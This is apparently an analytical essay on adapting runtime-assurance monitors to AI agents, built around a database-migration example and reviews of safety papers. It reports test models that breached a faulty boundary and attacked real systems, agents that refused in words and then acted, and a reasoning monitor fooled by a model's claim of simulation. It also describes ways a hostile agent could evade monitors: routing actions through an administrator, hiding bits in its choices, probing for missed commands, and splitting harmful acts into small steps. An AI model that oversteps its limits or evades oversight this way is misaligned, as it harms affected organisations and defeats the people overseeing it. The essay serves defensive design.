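| Garby and colleagues, LLMbda | Secret and untrusted data have no hidden influence on protected results | A guarantee about data flow |
| Costa and colleagues, FIDES | Secret data do not flow directly to outsiders | A narrower guarantee about data flow |
| Sterling, Agentic Redux | Every accepted change preserves the written rules | A guarantee about the system's own records |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeLoT | A particular plan, as modelled, satisfies the rules | A guarantee about the plan |
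| He and Yu, admission gate | A change has the required votes | The layout |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec | No safety theorem | The layout |
| Misra and colleagues, ADMITBench | No safety theorem | The layout, for offline tests |

The guarantees in the first four rows concern things inside the computer, such as labels, records and plans. None involves predicting what a tool call will do to the outside world, whereas the monitor in Auto GCAS predicts where the aircraft will go.

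### A test boundary that nobody had checked

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that a boundary around some of its tests had failed. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, adds a fourth.

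In each test, a model had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment, which an outside partner had built, was misconfigured and had a live internet connection. When the models came across real systems, they attacked them as part of the exercise.

The tests relied heavily on this boundary because Anthropic had left out the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks by its models, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic writes that such testing is safe only if the environment is properly contained. Neither the company nor its partner knew about the open connection until late July, although the earliest incident dates from January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

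As with the car on the wet road, safety depended on an assumption that was not checked while the system ran. Anthropic says testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A small program could also have tried to reach an outside address at regular intervals and stopped the test if it connected.

Such a check would not catch every failure of a boundary. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken through the boundary of an isolated test environment by using a previously unknown software flaw. In a different kind of incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

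In July Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it revised this view, finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly even when this could cause harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

The models also differed in how they responded to signs that the systems were real. One recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. Another stopped when it realised its target was real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the test. A third, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its actions until that evidence was unambiguous. The models'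 own judgement was therefore a poor substitute for the missing boundary.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. The monitor in its programming product would have blocked two of the three incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards also caught two, but missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

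That miss matters for any system that uses a second model as a judge. The judges in He and Yu's admission gate also read the agent's reasons for its proposed change. Using several judges helps less if they all rely on the same misleading account.

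## Which conditions of the guarantee hold for AI agents

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move two million customers' records from an old database to a new one. The agent can read and change both databases, run scripts, switch the company's website from one to the other, and email customers. A monitor checks each tool call before it runs.

The agent might misunderstand the request or obey an instruction an attacker hid in a customer record. Runtime assurance is supposed to prevent harm in either case, but only if the six conditions hold.

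### The right rule

Engineers can define some possible harms precisely. For example, a rule can forbid deleting an old database until every customer number in it appears exactly once in the new one, all account balances match, and a test has restored the backup. A program can check each of these conditions.

An agent could satisfy this rule and still cause other harms. Suppose the old database has a column called "no marketing", the new one has a column called "marketing", and the agent copies the values unchanged. Customers who had refused marketing emails start to receive them, even though all the customer numbers and balances match. Auto GCAS needed only the rule against hitting the ground. For a database migration, engineers can write a rule against each mistake they foresee, but nobody can list every such mistake in advance.

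Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) call this problem the specification bottleneck in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots that use large AI models. They point out that safety requirements are scattered across regulations, procedures, incident reports and unstated expectations. A language model can help turn these into formal rules, but a well-formed rule may still leave out an important exception.

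Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with tasks whose results an independent program can check. When an AI model translates software into another programming language, for example, engineers can check each translation against its source instead of proving that the translator is always right. This method suits a migration because a small program can convert each new record back to the old format and compare the two. The program would catch the marketing mistake only if whoever wrote it knew that the two columns have opposite meanings.

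*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) narrows the problem by separating needs from values. Needs are limits that a system must never break, such as not ruining someone financially, while values are goals to pursue as far as possible. Only the needs have to become rules. Some needs are common sense that nobody writes down, and for these the paper suggests asking a language model. In its example, a chatbot tells a child to microwave popcorn in a bowl without mentioning that the bowl must not be metal. GPT-4 pointed out the danger when shown the conversation. A model might notice the marketing mistake in the same way, but a rule that depends on a model's judgement cannot support a proof.

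### The true state

Software is easier to monitor than a machine in one respect. A distance sensor may be wrong by a few centimetres, but a monitor with its own access to a database can count the records exactly. The monitor has to do the counting itself, because a count reported by the agent is only as reliable as the agent.

Some relevant facts are outside the database. The backup file may exist but be unreadable. A forgotten program may still write to the old database every night. Querying the database also can't show how customers will understand an email.

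Bajcsy and Fisac include this limit in their mathematics. They distinguish the state of the world from z, the AI system's internal representation of it. People care about failures in the world, but a filter can guarantee only that

z is never in F, at any time

where F contains the representations that the system itself assesses as possible failures. If the representation is wrong, the guarantee can hold while a customer loses money. The remedy is caution: z stands for every state of the world that fits the evidence, and the system counts z as a failure if any of those states might be one. In the migration, a monitor that has no evidence of a successful test restore would have to treat the backup as useless and block the deletion.

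### A sound model

Databases behave predictably in ways that help a monitor. Most can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Engineers can also rehearse the whole migration on a copy of the database, which isn't possible for an aircraft's dive because nobody can exactly copy the aircraft, the air and the ground.

The copy leaves out whatever is connected to the real database. Suppose the new database splits the "name" column into two, and a billing program reads "name" on the first of each month. The rehearsal on the copy would succeed, but the billing program would fail when it next ran, three weeks later.

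Physics also limits how much can change in one step. A car's speed cannot change by more than a few metres per second in a second, so a monitor can calculate how long it can safely wait. A single database command can delete all two million records. Engineers can create a similar limit by restricting the agent to r records per second. If the monitor compares the databases every τ seconds and needs s seconds to stop the copying, a fault that the comparison can detect will damage at most

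r(τ + s) records

At 500 records per second, with a check every 10 seconds and 2 seconds to stop, the agent can migrate up to 6,000 records between passing one check and stopping after the next. The whole migration takes 67 minutes. At 50 records per second, the limit falls to 600 records, but the migration takes 11 hours. The company can choose a speed that keeps this number acceptable, as a driver near a wall can choose a speed that leaves room to stop.

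### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose giving powerful AI systems safety guarantees based on explicit models. Their design has three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's output, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to prove that the output meets the specification, or to put an upper limit on the probability that it does not. They also recommend a trusted backup system and a runtime monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong.

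Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that the verifier has proved safe will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a migration of 400 tool calls and an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is only 67 percent. Raising it to 99 percent requires an ε of at most about one in 40,000. The reply therefore works in principle, but a long task needs a very accurate model.

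Their second reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a predictable world. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

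Critics doubt that proofs about software can be extended to the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online reply, quotes one critic who points to the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had proved that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but not that the lander would land. The reply is that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, scientists would not have to simulate a human body to show that a virus cannot infect people. They could reject every virus with a protein that might help it enter a human cell, though this test would also exclude some useful gene therapies.

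Zac Hatfield-Dodds is sceptical of such biological proposals. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that one of them would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The disagreement is partly about how much a cautious model can leave out. For a database, it can leave out a great deal, because it can establish that a command changes only the customer table without predicting any of the new values.

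Human behavior is harder to capture in a simplified model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a cautious but correct model of human psychology. The post concedes much of this point, recommending the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. By that standard, the approach suits copying the customer records but not emailing the customers.

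A similar objection applies to specifications. A rule usually measures a proxy for harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy and the harm can diverge when a system optimises for the rule. For example, if the monitor compared only the number of records, an agent could replace missing customers with blank entries. The online reply is that specifications need to say only which states are off limits, and that other AI systems can search for gaps by generating examples that obey the rule but look wrong to a human. This search should find the blank entries, but it cannot show that no other gap exists.

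When a proof depends on a model, engineers have a reason to check the model while the system runs, as the plant monitor did on the simulated car. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real, which is true only if the guarantee has no conditions.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the strategy. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software but does not think it can replace other AI safety work, and he expects developers who build verified tools instead of general AI to lose to competitors. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that costs would fall over time because later AI systems could reuse the same specifications and verification methods. They also want this to be one of several approaches. The company in the example could reuse its migration rules with any agent,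 but each new kind of task would need new rules.

### Timely action

Timing is usually the easiest condition for a software agent to meet. Most database commands can wait for the monitor to finish a calculation, unlike a car moving toward a wall 20 m away. Simple rule checks on agents have taken a few milliseconds, and even a vote among several language models takes only seconds.

This condition is harder to meet when other people are using the database. Suppose the monitor confirms at 14:00:00 that the new database contains every record, a customer registers in the old one at 14:00:01, and the agent deletes the old one at 14:00:02. The check was correct when it was made, but the new customer's record is lost. Engineers can prevent this by blocking changes to the old database from the start of the check until the deletion is complete.

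Critics of guaranteed safe AI also argue that proofs will cover periods too short to be useful. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, short periods can be enough in a Simplex architecture, because the verifier only has to look a step or two ahead each time. This works if harm shows up within those steps or the backup can undo it later. In the migration, the billing failure appears after three weeks, so the old database has to stay usable for at least that long.

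### A safe fallback

Before the migration starts, the monitor can safely block any command, because the old database still works. It can also stop the copying at any time, as long as the agent has not changed the old records.

The risk rises when the website switches to the new database. Suppose this happens at 14:00, and at 14:20 the monitor detects that the agent has damaged thousands of phone numbers. By then, customers have placed 300 orders that exist only in the new database. The company would lose those orders if it returned to the old database, but the phone numbers would remain damaged if it kept using the new one. Stopping the website would prevent further harm but leave the company unable to trade.

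At 14:01 the system was still in the allowed set because nothing had visibly gone wrong, but it was outside the safe set because the monitor could no longer reverse the switch. The monitor should have refused the switch at 14:00 unless a separate program was already copying each new order to the old database, which would have made the switch reversible. Deleting the old database should be the last step, weeks later.

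No such preparation can recall a sent email. The monitor can hold messages for an hour to give someone time to find a mistake. Once an email is sent, the company can only send a correction, and if the email gave one customer's details to another, the harm is permanent.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that shutting a system down is not always safe and that the backup has to suit the situation. Switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road, for example, could cause a crash. Engineers can design a few fallback manoeuvres for a car and use them on every trip, though even these can be wrong, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. The right fallback for an AI agent, however, can change with every tool and every stage of a task.

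### No bypass

Engineers can give the database password to the monitor but not the agent, so the agent's commands reach the database only through the monitor. This control can be stricter than in a fighter aircraft, where the pilot can switch off Auto GCAS.

The monitor must be placed where it can check every command. If it approves a script that then connects to the database directly, that one approval covers thousands of commands nobody has checked, so the monitor should check each command at the database. The agent must also be unable to edit the monitor's rules, find the password in an old file, or exploit a flaw in the software around it. In 2026, AI models reached real organisations from test environments, which shows that developers can be wrong about such boundaries.

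An agent could also get around the monitor by having a person act for it. It could tell an administrator who has direct access that the migration is complete and the old database can be deleted, and the monitor would never receive the delete command. Bajcsy and Fisac address this by treating the person as part of the system. They model the interaction as a game in which the AI system must stay safe whatever the person does, within assumed limits. If those limits allow for an administrator who follows the agent's advice, the monitor has to check the message as strictly as the command. Wide limits make the monitor block many harmless messages, but narrow limits may exclude what the administrator actually does.

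An agent could also hide information in work that passes every check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The agent can then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. If ten migration plans were equally acceptable, the agent's choice among them could convey up to log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Few office tasks have a single correct answer, and an email to customers can be written acceptably in very many ways.

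### A hostile agent

The case for applying runtime assurance to agents is strongest when nobody can tell whether the agent is trustworthy. Even if an agent wants to destroy the customer records and plans better than any engineer, it can't get around a monitor that reads the databases itself, refuses every deletion until it has verified the copy and the backup, and is the only route to the database. Bajcsy and Fisac prove a similar theorem for any behaviour of the AI system, provided the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will work and people act within the assumed limits. Zheng and colleagues describe the same idea as separating a system's capability from its authority.

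No such filter is available yet for general agents, despite the theorem. Bajcsy and Fisac wrote in 2024 that engineers had built these filters only for systems whose states consist of physical quantities such as position and speed. They proposed using machine learning to build the monitor and the fallback for conversations, but did not test this. They expected learned components to provide only statistical assurance for the foreseeable future, which would not rule out rare disasters.

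Statistical assurance is much weaker against a hostile agent, because the agent can search for conditions in which the monitor fails. Wet brakes also make a car's monitor wrong, but roads get wet regardless of the monitor's weaknesses. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful command in a thousand. An agent that issues harmful commands at random may need hundreds of attempts to get one through, but an agent that can work out which commands the monitor misses needs only one attempt.

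A simple remedy for part of this problem is for the monitor to end the session after the first blocked command and wait for a human. Random attempts then succeed only one time in a thousand, but this latched design does not stop an agent that has predicted the monitor's mistakes. An agent can also split a harmful act into steps that each pass the check, such as copying a few customers' details every day, so the rule has to cover the total as well as each step.

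The threat is therefore greatest where the monitor relies on judgement. When a language model judges the wording of an email, its answer may depend on how carefully the agent has studied the model, while an exact rule about the database gives the same answer regardless.

### Agents that refuse and then act

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) make a different objection in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*. They call applying the Simplex architecture to language-model agents "non-trivial" because these agents fail through unreliable reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

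Yu and colleagues tested seven models, all old by the standards of late 2026, on four small tasks. In one, a user asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six models refused in words, but four of these then used their tools anyway, a pattern Yu and colleagues call safety drift. At least one of the four tried to delete the record. The others may have done less, because any tool call counted as a failure, even reading the file. Some agents also repeated the same step until they ran out of turns, in one case after computing the correct answer.

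Simplex never required engineers to know why the primary controller fails, so the results are a poor argument against it. A monitor at the database would block the deletion whether the agent had refused, agreed or said nothing. The study supports checking actions instead of statements, because an agent that refuses in conversation can still make the next tool call. The repeated steps are a different problem, since an agent can repeat steps without breaking a safety rule. A step limit would stop the agent, but the migration would remain unfinished.

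Yu and colleagues propose a supervision layer that compares each tool call with the agent's stated intentions, keeps its own record of progress, and can end the task. When they replayed the recorded failures, the layer flagged every case of safety drift before the agent changed anything. This evidence is limited because the layer reused logic from the program that had scored the runs, and no agent had a chance to try something else after a block. Comparing actions with stated intentions also gives the agent influence over the check, since a hostile agent would avoid stating a safe intention.

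### One layer or three

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a single monitor is not enough for an agent, because the necessary information arrives at three different times. A monitor can check whether the agent's plan fits the request and the rules before the agent acts. It can check whether the plan is safe in the agent's surroundings only after observing them, and whether each movement stays within safe limits only during execution.

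Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. The first layer rejects a plan that would disturb residents during rest periods, the second blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way, and the third stops the robot when someone steps into the corridor. In the migration, the corresponding checks would cover the plan, the state of both databases just before the switch, and each batch of records during copying.

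If the three layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all of them succeed is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers has a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all three work is at least 70 percent. It is 73 percent if the layers fail independently and 90 percent if they always fail together. Shared failures help here because each layer guards against a different danger, so all three have to work. With a group of judges who check the same change, shared failures make the group less reliable.

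The argument shows that a monitor has to check at several times, but not that it needs three separate components. Bensalem and colleagues reply that a single component making all the checks would still contain the three stages. Splitting the stages into separate components lets engineers test and measure them one at a time. The position paper does not test the design or settle how to estimate the probabilities for an agent whose every step depends on the previous ones.

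### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from physical machines | Does it apply to AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Intervene while recovery is still possible. | Yes. The monitor should require a tested way back before each risky step. |
| Keep the monitor and its inputs out of the controller's reach. | Yes. The agent should have neither the password nor access to the rules. |
| Check the assumptions while the system runs. | Yes. This includes testing backups and boundaries. |
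| Avoid interrupting people needlessly. | Yes. People who see too many warnings may approve them without reading. |
| Prove safety for every possible command. | Only for narrow tools, such as a database with a fixed set of commands. |
| Change an unsafe command as little as possible. | Only for tools that take quantities, such as a number of records. |
| Replace the controller without repeating the proof. | Only where the proof covers every command. |
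| Take the model and its limits from physics. | No. Engineers have to create limits, and cannot do so for every harm. |
| Rely on a few fallback manoeuvres. | No. A sent message has no equivalent of braking. |
| Predict failures from a miss rate in ordinary use. | No. A hostile agent can look for the commands that the monitor misses. |

Barrier-function filters are of limited use for AI agents because some unsafe commands can't be made safe by scaling them down. If an agent asks to change 5,000 records and only 1,000 are safe to change, a filter can reduce the number. But an email to the wrong customer has no smaller, safe version, so the monitor can only refuse or ask.

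Replacing the controller is also easier with a physical safety layer, such as the X-62A's safety trips, or with an exact rule about a database, because neither depends on which controller is in use. Measured probabilities depend on the controller, and Bensalem and colleagues say engineers would have to estimate them again whenever the underlying language model changes. A company that uses a model to judge its agent's emails would therefore need new tests after each update to the agent, even if the judge stayed the same.
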